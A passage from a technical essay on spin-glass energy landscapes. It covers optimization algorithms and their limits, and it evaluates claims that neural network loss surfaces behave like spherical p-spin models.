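| 4 | 1.732 | 1.794 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 88.9% |
| 100 | 1.990 | 2.731 | 72.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.999 | 3.180 | 62.9% |

The true depth keeps growing with p, roughly like √(log p). Two points at distance r have correlation of about exp(−pr²/2), so their values are nearly independent once r is a few times 1/√p. The sphere has room for about p^(d/2) points at that spacing, and the lowest of that many independent Gaussians is about −√(d·log p). Multiplying by √d gives a depth of √(log p) per dimension. The depth that Hessian descent reaches doesn't grow in the same way, because the curvature of a high-degree landscape is strong only near the sphere. For p = 100, half of the descent happens after the squared length passes 0.986.

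### Parisi's formula with one condition removed

We can see when Hessian descent finds the ground state by rewriting Parisi's formula. If ξ has no linear term, and B(q) = L − A(q), the formula becomes

depth = min ½ ∫₀¹ [ξ″(q)·B(q) + 1/B(q)] dq.

At each q, the bracket is smallest when B(q) = 1/√ξ″(q), where it equals 2√ξ″(q). If we could choose B this way at every q, the result would be the integral of √ξ″, the depth that Hessian descent reaches. But B has slope −α, and α cannot decrease, so B must be concave.

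If 1/√ξ″ is concave, this choice of α is allowed and Hessian descent reaches the ground state up to a small error. For example, when ξ(q) = q² + q⁴/12, the ground state depth and the depth Hessian descent reaches are both 1.5245. In the 3-spin model, 1/√(6q) is convex. The corresponding α is 0.204/q^(3/2), which falls as q rises and so can't describe a distribution of overlaps. The depth the algorithm reaches is therefore given by Parisi's formula without the condition that α never decreases, and removing that condition can only lower the minimum.

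A linear term in ξ needs special care, because ξ″ does not contain it. For ξ(q) = q + q⁴, the integral of √ξ″ is 1.732, the same as without the linear term. Huang and Sellke (2021), in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses*, give the correct formula. If ξ′(1) ≥ ξ″(1), the reachable depth is √ξ′(1), which is also the true depth. Otherwise, find the overlap s at which ξ′(s) = s·ξ″(s), and then

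depth reached = s·√ξ″(s) + ∫ₛ¹ √ξ″(t) dt.

In the example, 1 + 4s³ = 12s³, so s = ½ and the algorithm reaches a depth of 0.866 + 1.299 = 2.165. By the comparison bound, the true depth is at most √5 ≈ 2.236, so the algorithm reaches at least 96.8% of it.

### Message passing on the cube

In the SK model the path must end at a corner of a cube, a constraint that Hessian descent does not enforce. In 2018 Montanari found an algorithm that does, based on approximate message passing. At each iteration, the method computes the gradient at the current point and subtracts a correction for the influence of earlier iterations. After the correction, the d coordinates behave like independent draws from one distribution, so a calculation for a single random coordinate predicts the result of the whole run.

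As Montanari describes the algorithm, it also moves outwards from the centre in small steps, each orthogonal to the current point. Let m_t be the value of a typical coordinate when the average squared coordinate has reached t. It changes according to dm_t = √ξ″(t)·U_t dB_t, where B is a Brownian motion and U_t is a step size that may depend on the coordinate's history. The depth reached is

∫₀¹ ξ″(t)·E[U_t] dt,

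under the conditions that ξ″(t)·E[U_t²] = 1 at every t and that m₁ lies between −1 and 1.

Without the second condition, the best choice is U_t = 1/√ξ″(t), which again gives the integral of √ξ″. For SK, where ξ″ = 1, the depth would be 1. But m₁ would then be a standard Gaussian, which falls outside the allowed range 32% of the time. The best step sizes that keep m₁ within that range give 0.763, the true SK depth.

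The algorithm reaches energies arbitrarily close to the SK ground state energy because α increases over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Semidefinite relaxation, a standard technique in computer science, reaches about 83% of that energy.

Ahmed El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke extended the method to mixed models on the cube. The depth it reaches is again the minimum of Parisi's formula with α allowed to decrease, if some α attains that minimum. Subag conjectured that Hessian descent would also work on the cube with a correction added to the energy, and he reports that Jekel, Sandhu and Shi recently proved this for SK.

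The idea for all these algorithms came from the tree of near-minima. Each branch runs from the centre to a near-minimum in a series of orthogonal steps. When α increases continuously, the branch stays close to the lowest energy at every distance from the centre, so an algorithm can follow it in small steps. In the pure 3-spin model, the tree has no branching points between the centre and its ends, and the path that the algorithm builds stays above the lowest energy at every distance from the centre.

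### Why overlap gaps stop algorithms

Huang and Sellke proved that no Lipschitz algorithm can reach a lower energy. They treat an algorithm as a function that takes the coefficients of a landscape and returns a point in the ball. The algorithm is Lipschitz if changing the coefficients by a Euclidean distance δ moves the output by at most Cδ/√d, where the constant C does not depend on d.

They need only a weaker property, called overlap concentration. Suppose an algorithm is run on two landscapes whose coefficients have correlation r. The algorithm is overlap-concentrated if, for every r, the overlap of the two outputs is almost always close to its average. Lipschitz algorithms have this property because of the same concentration inequality that keeps the depth nearly constant between draws.

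David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced an argument that uses this property to show that an overlap gap is an obstacle for algorithms. The average overlap of the outputs increases continuously with r, from 0 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 1 if the algorithm returns points on the sphere and has no preferred direction. We can therefore choose r so that the average overlap is 0.7. If no two points below some energy have an overlap between 0.5 and 0.9, even when they belong to two correlated landscapes, the two outputs can't both lie below that energy.

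Pairs give only a partial answer, because a gap between pairs may exist only near the ground state. For the pure 10-spin model on the cube, the pair count showed a gap at 95% of the maximum depth but none at 90%. Huang and Sellke closed this distance by looking at many points at once:

1. Suppose an overlap-concentrated algorithm goes deeper than the threshold by some fixed ε.
2. Take a tree with many levels and assign a landscape to each end of a branch. The higher up two branches separate, the less randomness their landscapes share.
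3. Run the algorithm on every landscape. By overlap concentration, each pair of outputs has nearly the overlap that the tree prescribes, once the correlations have been chosen to suit the algorithm.
4. Use Guerra's interpolation to bound the average depth of any set of points with these overlaps. The bound is Parisi's formula evaluated at a product of two functions, one that never decreases and one that falls at each level of branching.
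5. With enough branching, the second function can fall as fast as we like, so the product can approximate the decreasing α that gives the algorithmic threshold. The average depth is then below the threshold plus ε, a contradiction.

Conversely, message passing can build such trees. For example, once the point reaches squared length 0.6, we can give it two different random kicks and continue separately from each. The two outputs have the same energy and an overlap of about 0.6. Huang and Sellke also showed that simpler configurations would not suffice for spherical landscapes without a linear term. If a tree doesn't contain a full binary tree of a given number of levels, points arranged in that tree exist somewhat below the algorithmic threshold energy.

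The original theorem covers landscapes with even degrees, and the authors' later work extends it to odd degrees, including the 3-spin model.

### What the lower bound covers

The class of Lipschitz algorithms includes gradient descent, message passing, methods that use higher derivatives and a version of Langevin dynamics, all run for a number of steps that does not grow with d. It leaves out some efficient algorithms. For example, the theorem does not automatically apply to a method that takes 100·log d gradient steps. Hessian descent is not Lipschitz because it uses extreme eigenvectors, so Huang and Sellke outlined a separate argument for it.

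Proving limits for general polynomial-time algorithms also seems difficult, and a geometric obstacle may not be enough. For example, random XORSAT, a system of linear equations modulo 2, has isolated solutions that local searches fail to find, but its special structure allows a change of variables that makes the problem easy.

A problem is not necessarily hard when its typical near-minima form separate groups. In some models related to the perceptron, a simple neural network, almost all solutions are isolated, but algorithms still find solutions in rare connected clusters. The proof for Gaussian landscapes depends on whether continuously branching trees of near-minima exist at all, even if a random near-minimum almost never belongs to one.

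### Gradient descent and Langevin dynamics in pure models

People usually train models with methods that resemble gradient descent, which always follows the steepest downhill direction, or Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise whose strength depends on a temperature. They rarely use Hessian descent or message passing.

In 1993, Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan predicted the energy that these dynamics reach in the pure models. They let d go to infinity at a fixed time, so that two functions describe the whole process. C(t, s) is the overlap between the positions at times t and s, and R(t, s) is the response at time t to a small push at time s. For gradient descent from a random start, the energy per parameter at time t is −∫₀ᵗ ξ′(C(t, s))·R(t, s) ds, and C and R satisfy a closed pair of equations.

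In their solution the system slows down but never settles, which physicists call ageing, and it gradually loses all memory of its starting point. At low temperature its depth approaches 2√((p − 1)/p), or 1.633 for p = 3. The system approaches marginal minima, whose lowest Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero.

Sellke (2023) proved in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* that this depth is correct for Langevin dynamics at low temperature. One half of the proof shows that the dynamics gets at least this deep. Near a saddle with a positive fraction of downhill directions, noise pushes the system off the saddle, and its displacement grows exponentially along those directions. At temperature T, the energy falls by at least about d·T in a time of order T, while the approximation error is only of order d·T^(3/2). The energy keeps falling until the system is close to a marginal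 or stable minimum, and in a pure model all such minima are at least about 1.633 deep (for p = 3). This half of the proof holds from any starting point and for times up to e^(cd).

The other half shows that the dynamics reaches no lower energy, by approximating it with a Lipschitz algorithm and applying the bound above. This argument requires a starting point chosen independently of the landscape and a running time that does not grow with d.

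The theorem does not cover gradient descent without noise. Running Langevin dynamics at temperature T for a fixed time is comparable to running gradient descent for 1/T times as long, which diverges as T goes to zero. Sellke therefore could not show that gradient descent reaches the same depth in a time independent of d.

### Mixed models and the starting point

In a pure model, the energy determines the shift of the Hessian, so all marginal minima have the same energy. In a mixed model, marginal minima can have different energies. For example, if ξ(q) = ½q³ + ½q⁴, a stationary point is marginal when the shift is 2√ξ″(1) = 6. The shift is three times the depth from the cubic part plus four times the depth from the quartic part. A point with depths of 0.762 and 0.929 is marginal, since 3 × 0.762 + 4 × 0.929 ≈ 6, and its total depth is 1.691. A point with depths of 0.80 and 0.90 is also marginal,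 and its total depth is 1.70.

Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019) studied gradient descent in this landscape in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*. They numerically solved the equations for infinite d, using starting points drawn with probability proportional to exp(−H/T). When T was about 1 or higher, the depth approached 1.6905, the value at which minima become the most numerous stationary points. When T was below roughly 0.91, gradient descent went deeper and the end point kept some overlap with the start. In the pure 3-spin model, gradient descent never went deeper than the threshold from starting temperatures high enough for a system to equilibrate in a fixed time.

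The integral of √ξ″ is 1.6995, so if a Lipschitz algorithm produces the starting point, gradient descent run for a fixed time can improve on 1.6905 by at most 0.009. Parisi's formula gives a ground state of 1.733.

*On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) questioned even the result for random starts. It studied landscapes that combine a term of degree 2 or 3 with a second term of degree up to 13. Gradient descent from random starts stopped at a higher energy than the threshold, and the gap was larger when the two degrees were further apart. The end points were still marginal minima, but they appeared to depend on the start. The paper could not exclude that this dependence disappears at much longer times, and the effect was very weak in the landscape with degrees 3 and 4.

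*Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020) compares finite-size simulations with the equations for infinite d. In a model that mixes degrees 2 and 3, unlike in pure models, the final energy depends on the starting temperature once that temperature is low enough. We therefore have no formula for the energy that gradient descent reaches in a general mixed model.

### Bounds from marginal minima

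Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Algorithm-independent bounds on complex optimization through the statistics of marginal optima*, proposed a way to bound the energy an algorithm reaches without analysing its dynamics. In hard landscapes, gradient descent, Langevin dynamics and message passing tend to end at marginal minima. If so, their final energies must lie in the range where such minima exist, and we can calculate that range by counting stationary points with the shift fixed at its marginal value.

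For ξ(q) = ½q³ + ½q⁴, the average count is exponentially large at depths from 1.644 to 1.716, and largest at 1.68. This range contains every value found above for an algorithm and ends 0.017 short of the ground state. For the pure 3-spin model, the range is the single depth 1.633.

Kent-Dobias tested the idea on a non-Gaussian landscape, the negative of a sum of squared random functions, with 16 to 2,048 variables. As the number of variables grew, gradient descent and a form of message passing both ended at marginal minima, and their energies fell inside the predicted range. Message passing usually went below the energy at which minima become dominant, while gradient descent often did not reach that energy.

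The bounds are often loose, and they rest on the observation that algorithms end at marginal minima, which nobody has proved in general. But unlike the Lipschitz bound, the method does not need a Gaussian landscape.

### The shape of level sets

Another approach is to look at all the points at a given energy, instead of only the stationary ones. At low enough energies, this level set breaks into separate pieces, and an algorithm that moves downhill may be unable to get from one piece to another.

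Kent-Dobias calculated the average Euler characteristic of the level sets in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2024). The Euler characteristic is a number that increases with separate pieces and can become negative when a set has many holes. For a Gaussian landscape, the average changes from a large negative to a large positive value at a depth of

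2√(ξ·(ξ′ − ξ)/ξ′), with ξ and ξ′ taken at overlap 1.

Kent-Dobias calls this the shattering energy. In pure models it equals the energy at which minima take over, and that is also the algorithmic threshold. In mixed models, all three separate, and their order can change:

| Depth | q³ | ½q³ + ½q⁴ | q³ + q¹⁶/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering energy | 1.633 | 1.6903 | 1.767 |
| Minima become the most numerous | 1.633 | 1.6905 | 1.8209 |
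| Reached by the best Lipschitz algorithms | 1.633 | 1.6995 | 1.803 |
| Ground state | 1.657 | 1.733 | 1.821 |

In the second landscape, the best algorithms reach energies below the level at which minima become more common than saddles, but in the third they stop above it.

The Euler characteristic does not determine which piece of the level set a typical point belongs to. Kent-Dobias's *New characterizations of level-set topology in mean-field complex landscapes* summarises work from 2026 that addresses this with random walks. A walker starts at a typical point, stays on the level set, and keeps moving in roughly the same direction for a long time before turning. If its position eventually becomes uncorrelated with its starting point, that point belongs to a piece that spans the whole system.

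In mixed models with two similar degrees, such as 3 and 4, typical points stop belonging to a spanning piece at the energy where minima begin to dominate. Kent-Dobias conjectures that gradient descent stops at this transition. More sophisticated algorithms can reach lower energies because spanning pieces still exist there, although typical points no longer belong to them. When the degrees are far apart, the algorithmic threshold is above the energy where minima begin to dominate, so the transition must be too. Kent-Dobias has not yet calculated the transition's energy in that case.

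## Mapping a network's loss to a spherical spin glass

The calculations so far all start from a known covariance function ξ, but a neural network's loss doesn't come with one. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to supply it. They argued that, under several simplifying assumptions, the loss of a network with p layers of weights is the pure p-spin landscape on a sphere. They wanted to explain why large networks trained from different random starts perform very similarly, even though their losses have many local minima.

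### From the network to a polynomial

The derivation below uses the example of a small network that sorts 10 × 10 images into two classes. It has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, giving p = 3 layers of weights and 20,100 weights in total. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

1. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the output Y is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the pixel value where it starts, times the three weights along it, times a switch that is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. This network has 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, paths.
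2. Replace each switch with an independent coin flip that gives 1 with the same probability ρ on every path, and average over the flips. Every switch becomes the constant ρ, and the output becomes a polynomial of degree 3 in the weights.
3. Replace the pixel values with independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawing a fresh one for every path.
4. Assume that the network works almost as well if its weights take only Λ distinct values, where Λ is the p-th root of the number of paths. Here Λ = 100.
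5. Assume that these values occur evenly across the connections, so that every ordered triple of them lies on the same number of paths. There are 100³ triples and a million paths, so each triple occurs once. Up to a constant factor, the output is now Σ X_ijk w_i w_j w_k, with i, j and k running from 1 to 100.
6. Make the loss linear in Y. For the absolute loss |y − Y|, the label y takes the values S and −S, where S is the largest output that any weights can produce. The loss is then S − Y or S + Y. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yY), replace the maximum with another coin flip that is independent of Y. The numbers X_ijk are as likely to be positive as negative, so the sign in front of Y makes no difference and the label drops out.
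7. Fix the sum of the squared weights at Λ and write w = √Λ·x, so that x lies on the unit sphere.

With the paper's normalisation and up to constants, the loss is √Λ·Σ X_ijk x_i x_j x_k, which is the landscape H(x) = √d·F(x) of the pure 3-spin model with d = 100. In general, the degree of the polynomial equals the number of weight layers, because each path contains one weight per layer.

### What the assumptions cost

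| Assumption | What it achieves | In a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the input and the weights | Removes the switches and leaves a polynomial | False: the input and the weights determine every switch |
| Every path has its own independent Gaussian input | Makes the landscape Gaussian and isotropic | False: in the example, each pixel feeds 10,000 paths |
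| Λ distinct weight values are enough | Reduces 20,100 weights to 100 variables | Doubtful when so few values have to be enough |
| The distinct values occur evenly across the connections | Makes every product of p weights equally common | No known reason for it |
| The squared weights have a fixed sum | Puts the problem on a sphere | Roughly plausible, since training often penalises large weights |
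| The loss is linear in the output | Turns the loss itself into a p-spin landscape | False once training brings the loss close to its floor at zero |

In the example, the model differs greatly from the network. The mapped landscape has a million independent random coefficients, but an image supplies only 100 pixel values. The model also keeps only one distinct weight value for every 201 weights, so 99.5% of the weights must be redundant. Choromanska and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 95% of a network's parameters were redundant. They also trained a network whose weights could take only three values, and its accuracy on a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, dropped by less than 2.5%.

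To justify the weight sharing, *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* proves that if the reduced network classifies at most a fraction ε of the data differently from the original, the signs of the two outputs have a correlation of at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε), which is 0.90 for ε = 0.025. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a small ε, since two networks that are each right on 95% of images can disagree on up to 10% of them.

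A high correlation is also not enough to support the conclusions that follow, because they concern stationary points, and two functions can have almost the same values everywhere but very different numbers of stationary points. For example, x² has one stationary point, and adding 0.001·sin(1000x) changes its value by at most 0.001 but gives it about 320. So even a good approximation to the loss at every choice of weights might have the wrong number of minima.

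In the model, Y also averages to zero over new inputs for any fixed weights, so every network has the same expected loss on new data and there is nothing to learn. Averaging the training loss over 60,000 independent inputs doesn't change this expected loss, but it shrinks the variations around it by a factor of about 245. A deep minimum of the training loss in the model is therefore only a good fit to random noise.

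### The predicted band and the MNIST experiments

If we accept the mapping, the counts of stationary points from the pure p-spin model also apply to the network's loss. A network with three weight layers should have nearly all its minima in a narrow band, with depths between 1.633 and 1.657, and minima above the band should be exponentially rare. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, ends in this band. They argued that reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long and be of little use, because it often means overfitting.

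This is less reassuring for deeper networks. The gap between the top of the band and the ground state is 1.4% of the magnitude of the ground-state energy for three weight layers, 11% for ten and 27% for a hundred. So if the mapping held for very deep networks, typical minima would not be especially close to the best one.

The experiments compared simulated spin glasses with neural networks. The spin glasses had 25 to 500 variables, and SGD ran from 1,000 random starts for each size. The networks had one hidden layer and trained on MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. At each of several widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, 1,000 networks trained for 200 passes through the data.

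In both systems, the final losses clustered more tightly as the size grew. Training losses ranged from roughly 0.115 to 0.135 with 25 hidden units and from roughly 0.065 to 0.069 with 250, so the spread fell from about 16% of the typical loss to about 6%.

To check what kind of points SGD had found, the group then computed the Hessian's eigenvalues for networks with 10 to 100 hidden units. They counted eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude as zero. At most about 1.5% of the eigenvalues were negative in any of these networks, and often none were. On some small networks, they also found that SGD did at least as well as simulated annealing, which makes random changes instead of using gradients and so is less prone to stopping at saddles.

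The correlation between training loss and test loss across runs fell steadily with width:

| Hidden units | Correlation of training and test loss |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.41 |

This supports the advice not to seek the lowest possible training loss in a large network, though that advice doesn't depend on the spin glass.

The experiments are a weak test of the mapping. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so the mapping gives the pure 2-spin model, whose landscape has only two local minima and no band. The simulated spin glasses had energies per variable between about −1.3 and −1.6, which fits degree 3. The experiments therefore compare a network with a landscape of a different degree from the one the mapping assigns to it. The main similarity, that results vary less in larger systems, is also common in systems unrelated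 to spin glasses.

### The saddle-point argument

A year earlier, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) had reached a similar view of the landscape without deriving it from the network. It started from the Bray–Dean relation, under which a stationary point with a high error almost certainly has many downhill directions. If each direction at a stationary point were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, 20 directions would all curve up about once in a million cases. The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix repel one another, so it is even rarer for all of them to be positive.

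Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddles slow training down more than poor local minima do. If the curvature along the only downhill direction at a saddle is −0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent increases its distance from the saddle by 0.1% per step, and needs about 6,900 steps to go from a distance of 0.001 to 1. On a plot of the loss, this slow escape looks like a local minimum. Newton's method does worse because it divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step, so the method jumps to the saddle.

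Their remedy was to divide by the absolute value of the curvature. In the example, this doubles the distance from the saddle at every step, so ten steps are enough.

They also tested whether the relation between error and index holds for real networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They searched for stationary points with Newton's method, which is attracted to stationary points of any index. On MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting near points on the paths of earlier training runs and half near random weights. On CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data and searched from there.

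The stationary points lay along a rising curve, with more downhill directions at higher errors. The distribution of Hessian eigenvalues moved towards negative values at higher errors, as the theory predicts, but it didn't have the predicted semicircular shape. It also had a large peak at zero, which the pure p-spin landscape lacks.

In a larger test, SGD on a network with seven hidden layers stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to the new method reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. This shows that SGD had stopped too early, but it doesn't prove that saddles stopped it. A long valley with very uneven curvature would also slow gradient descent, and dividing by the curvature would help there as well.

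The two groups agree that poor local minima are rare in large networks but differ on whether saddles are a practical problem. Choromanska and colleagues found no sign that SGD had stopped at poor saddles. The networks and training schedules differed, so their results don't contradict each other.

### Criticisms and replies

Members of the group were the first to criticize the mapping. In *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) acknowledged that it relies on "possibly unrealistic assumptions" and asked whether some of them could be dropped. They still thought the experiments pointed to a real connection.

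Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, gave a partial answer. He noted that the mapped loss contains neither the labels nor the nonlinearity, so it is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. He then kept only the coin-flip assumption and used real inputs, real labels, unshared weights and a squared loss. Averaged over the flips, the network becomes a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. For such networks he proved, under mild conditions on the data, that every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle.

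This guarantee is stronger than the band and needs fewer assumptions. The 3-spin model has exponentially many minima at different heights, while all minima in Kawaguchi's model have the same height. The band therefore seems to come from the assumptions he dropped, or from treating the loss as linear.

Kawaguchi also found saddles that a Gaussian landscape almost never has. An example is a chain of single weights trained to multiply to 1. With two weights, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a saddle at zero, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. With three weights, ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² also has a saddle at zero, but every second derivative vanishes there, so the Hessian does not show which directions lower the loss. Huang and Deng add that Kawaguchi's theorem for the squared loss does not extend to the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classification.

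Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, dropped the restriction to ReLUs. They approximated an arbitrary activation function by straight pieces and replaced the choice of piece at each unit with an independent random variable. This gives the same p-spin landscape plus a fixed polynomial of lower degree in the weights, and the activation function affects the landscape only through this polynomial. The complexity is unchanged, but the polynomial changes the prefactor in the average number of stationary points and loosens the limits on the index within the band by up to two.

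Baskerville and colleagues argue that extending the mapping beyond ReLUs strengthens it, because a mapping that worked only for ReLUs would have been suspicious. But they also point out that the choice of activation function can make a large difference to training, which the mapping can't account for.

They also directly tested the assumption that the switches are independent with a common probability. If it held, every neuron would be active on nearly the same share of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a probability of one half, the shares would differ between neurons by only about 0.005. They measured the shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, untrained and trained, on MNIST and on Gaussian noise.

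The share of inputs on which a neuron was active varied widely between neurons in every case except an untrained fully connected network on Gaussian noise. The share of neurons active on each input varied little for ReLU networks, except when a fully connected network trained on MNIST received noise. So the coin flips describe the activity of a whole network reasonably well, but they describe individual neurons poorly after training.

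In a 2024 talk, *Machine Learning and Random Matrices*, Keating conceded that some or perhaps all of the assumptions are questionable, and that the overall distribution of Hessian eigenvalues looks nothing like the semicircle the mapping implies. In defence of the approach, he noted that the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues closely match those of random symmetric matrices. However, many kinds of random matrix share these gap statistics, whatever their overall eigenvalue distribution, so the match is not evidence for a spin glass in particular. Keating's more recent models keep the gap statistics and drop the assumption of Gaussian matrices.

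Another difficulty is that the squared and hinge losses can't go below zero, and a network with enough parameters can reach zero exactly. The minimum of a Gaussian landscape is a random number with a continuous distribution, so it has zero probability of equaling a value fixed in advance. In the mapping, the absolute loss reaches zero only because S is defined as the largest possible output, while real labels don't depend on what the network can produce. For the hinge loss, the coin flip removes the lower bound of zero.

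In the 3-spin model, near-minima form separate groups. By contrast, Huang and Deng describe a proof by Quynh Nguyen that, for networks with piecewise-linear activations and far more parameters than necessary, the weights whose loss is below any given level form a single connected set.

### The network as a function of its input

If a very wide network's weights are fixed at random, its output as a function of its input is approximately a Gaussian landscape. The output is a sum of many independent contributions, one from each unit in the last hidden layer, so by the central limit theorem its values at any few inputs are close to jointly Gaussian. This argument doesn't need coin flips or shared weights.

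With one hidden layer we can calculate the covariance. Restrict the inputs to a sphere on which the weighted input z to each hidden unit has variance s, and let q be the overlap of two inputs after scaling to the unit sphere. For a sine activation, the covariance of the outputs per hidden unit is

E[sin z · sin z′] = e^(−s)·sinh(sq).

The power series of sinh has only odd powers with positive coefficients, so this is a mixed spin model. At s = 1 it is 0.368q + 0.061q³ + 0.003q⁵ + ⋯.

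If the hidden layer is much wider than the input, so that the Gaussian approximation also holds at the extremes, we can use the condition for a single group, ξ′(1) ≥ ξ″(1), which here becomes s·tanh(s) ≤ 1. This holds for s up to about 1.2. So the near-minima form one group when the inputs are small, but for larger inputs the sine oscillates enough to break that group up.

When the input dimension and the width grow in proportion, the output is still Gaussian at any few fixed inputs, but a search over all inputs can find ones that are unusually well matched to the weights. Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, calculated the near-minima in this case. They let the input range over all of space, with a penalty on its length, and looked for unusually low outputs. These are typically larger in magnitude than the output at an ordinary input by a factor of about the square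 root of the width, which is 100 for a width of 10,000.

The calculation uses the replica trick, with one overlap matrix for each layer. Once the overlaps in one layer are known, the weighted inputs to the next layer are Gaussian with that covariance, so the layers form a chain. The equations are solved iteratively. Each round sweeps forwards through the layers to update the overlaps and backwards to update a second set of matrices that enforce them. Four or five rounds are usually enough. The procedure can't break replica symmetry by itself, so it is started with a slight asymmetry to check whether the asymmetry grows.

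The results depend on the activation function:

| Network with random weights | Near-minima over inputs |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sine | One group above a temperature of about 0.22, apparently full replica symmetry breaking below it |
| Shallow, tanh or ReLU | One group at every temperature tested |
| Any depth, linear | One group (exact solution) |

A landscape with a single group can still have several local minima. In a small example with tanh units, Winer and Hanin saw several, one of which clearly dominated. They checked the theory by sampling 50 random tanh networks of width 200, and the measured energies agreed well with the predictions. The check covers only a case without replica symmetry breaking, where sampling is easy. The finding for the sine network comes from the equations alone.

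They also point out that Parisi's tree conflicts with the representations that training produces. Language models often represent analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" as parallelograms. In a tree of near-minima, any three points form a triangle whose two longest sides are equal, and this can't hold for every three corners of a parallelogram. In a square with sides of length 1, for example, two sides and a diagonal form a triangle with sides 1, 1 and 1.41. Representations with this structure therefore can't be arranged like the near-minima of a spin glass.

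### A checklist for claims that a loss "is" a spin glass

1. Find out what the variables are. Results about the inputs of a network with random weights don't carry over to the weights of a network in training.
2. Count the independent random numbers in the model and in the data. If the model has a million and each example has 100, most of the model's randomness is an assumption.
3. Test whether the covariance depends only on the overlap. In a pure p-spin model, points with zero overlap have independent energies, whereas two orderings of the same hidden units can have almost no overlap and exactly the same loss.
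4. Replace the labels with random ones. If the model's predictions stay the same, it can't explain why some weights generalise better than others.
5. Work out the degree p and the number of variables d for the network in the experiment. A network with one hidden layer gives p = 2, where there is no band of minima, and d may be far smaller than the number of weights.
6. Check whether the real loss reaches zero, and whether the model's loss can do so without a constant chosen for that purpose.
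7. Ask what else would produce the same result. Final losses that bunch together in larger networks are weak evidence, while a match in the Hessian's full spectrum or in the overlaps between independent solutions would be much harder to get by accident.
8. Separate claims about which stationary points exist from claims about where training stops, and look for evidence of each.

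## When the loss is a sum of squares

A squared loss has a floor at zero, and a Gaussian landscape does not. To see what this floor changes, we can keep the isotropic Gaussian functions and add up their squares:

H(x) = ½ Σ F_i(x)², with E[F_i(x)F_i(y)] = ξ(⟨x,y⟩).

The n functions F_i are independent, and a point where H is zero solves n random equations in d unknowns. At a point chosen independently of the equations, the energy per equation, u = H/n, is about ξ(1)/2.

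The constant term ξ(0) is the variance of a random offset in F_i that does not depend on x. At a solution, the rest of F_i has to cancel this offset. Noise in a training label acts in the same way.

### Many more equations than parameters

At a fixed x, H(x) is a sum of n independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when n is large. If two Gaussian variables have mean zero and covariance c, their squares have covariance 2c². For two points with overlap q, therefore,

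Cov(H(x), H(y)) = n · ¼ · 2ξ(q)² = (n/2)·ξ(q)².

So H is approximately the constant nξ(1)/2 plus √(α/2) times a Gaussian landscape with covariance function ξ(q)². If that landscape has depth D, the lowest energy per equation is about

u ≈ ξ(1)/2 − D/√(2α).

For ξ(q) = ξ₀ + ξ_p·q^p, the square contains terms of degree p and 2p, and the degree-p terms dominate when ξ₀ is large. As Montanari and Subag point out, the pure p-spin landscape of Choromanska and colleagues is thus the limit of a squared loss with far more data points than parameters.

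The Gaussian approximation must hold about √d standard deviations below the mean, where the minimum of H lies. For a sum of n terms, this requires n to be much larger than d.

### Linear equations by hand

For ξ(t) = 1 + t, the equations are linear: F_i(x) = g_i + ⟨a_i, x⟩, where g_i and the entries of a_i are independent standard Gaussians. Solving them means finding a unit vector x with Ax = −g, where A is the matrix with rows a_i.

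When n is less than d, the shortest solution of Ax = −g has squared length gᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹g, which is close to α/(1 − α). We can lengthen it by adding any vector that A sends to zero, so a solution of length 1 exists if α/(1 − α) is at most 1, which means α ≤ ½. With n = 250 and d = 1,000, the shortest solution has squared length of about 1/3, and we add a vector of squared length about 2/3 from a space of 750 dimensions. The solutions of length 1 form a sphere of dimension d − n − 1 = 749.

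Above α = ½, the lowest energy is positive. Montanari and Subag prove a lower bound on it for every ξ:

u ≥ ½·(√ξ(1) − √(ξ′(1)/α))² whenever α > ξ′(1)/ξ(1).

The argument resembles the comparison bound on the depth. The length of the vector (F₁(x), …, F_n(x)) is the maximum of Σ v_i F_i(x) over unit vectors v. A comparison theorem for minima of maxima lets us replace this sum with √ξ(1)·⟨v, g⟩ + √ξ′(1)·⟨h, x⟩, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors in n and d dimensions. The maximizing v points along g and the minimizing x points opposite h, so the minimum length over x is at least about √(nξ(1)) − √(dξ′(1)).

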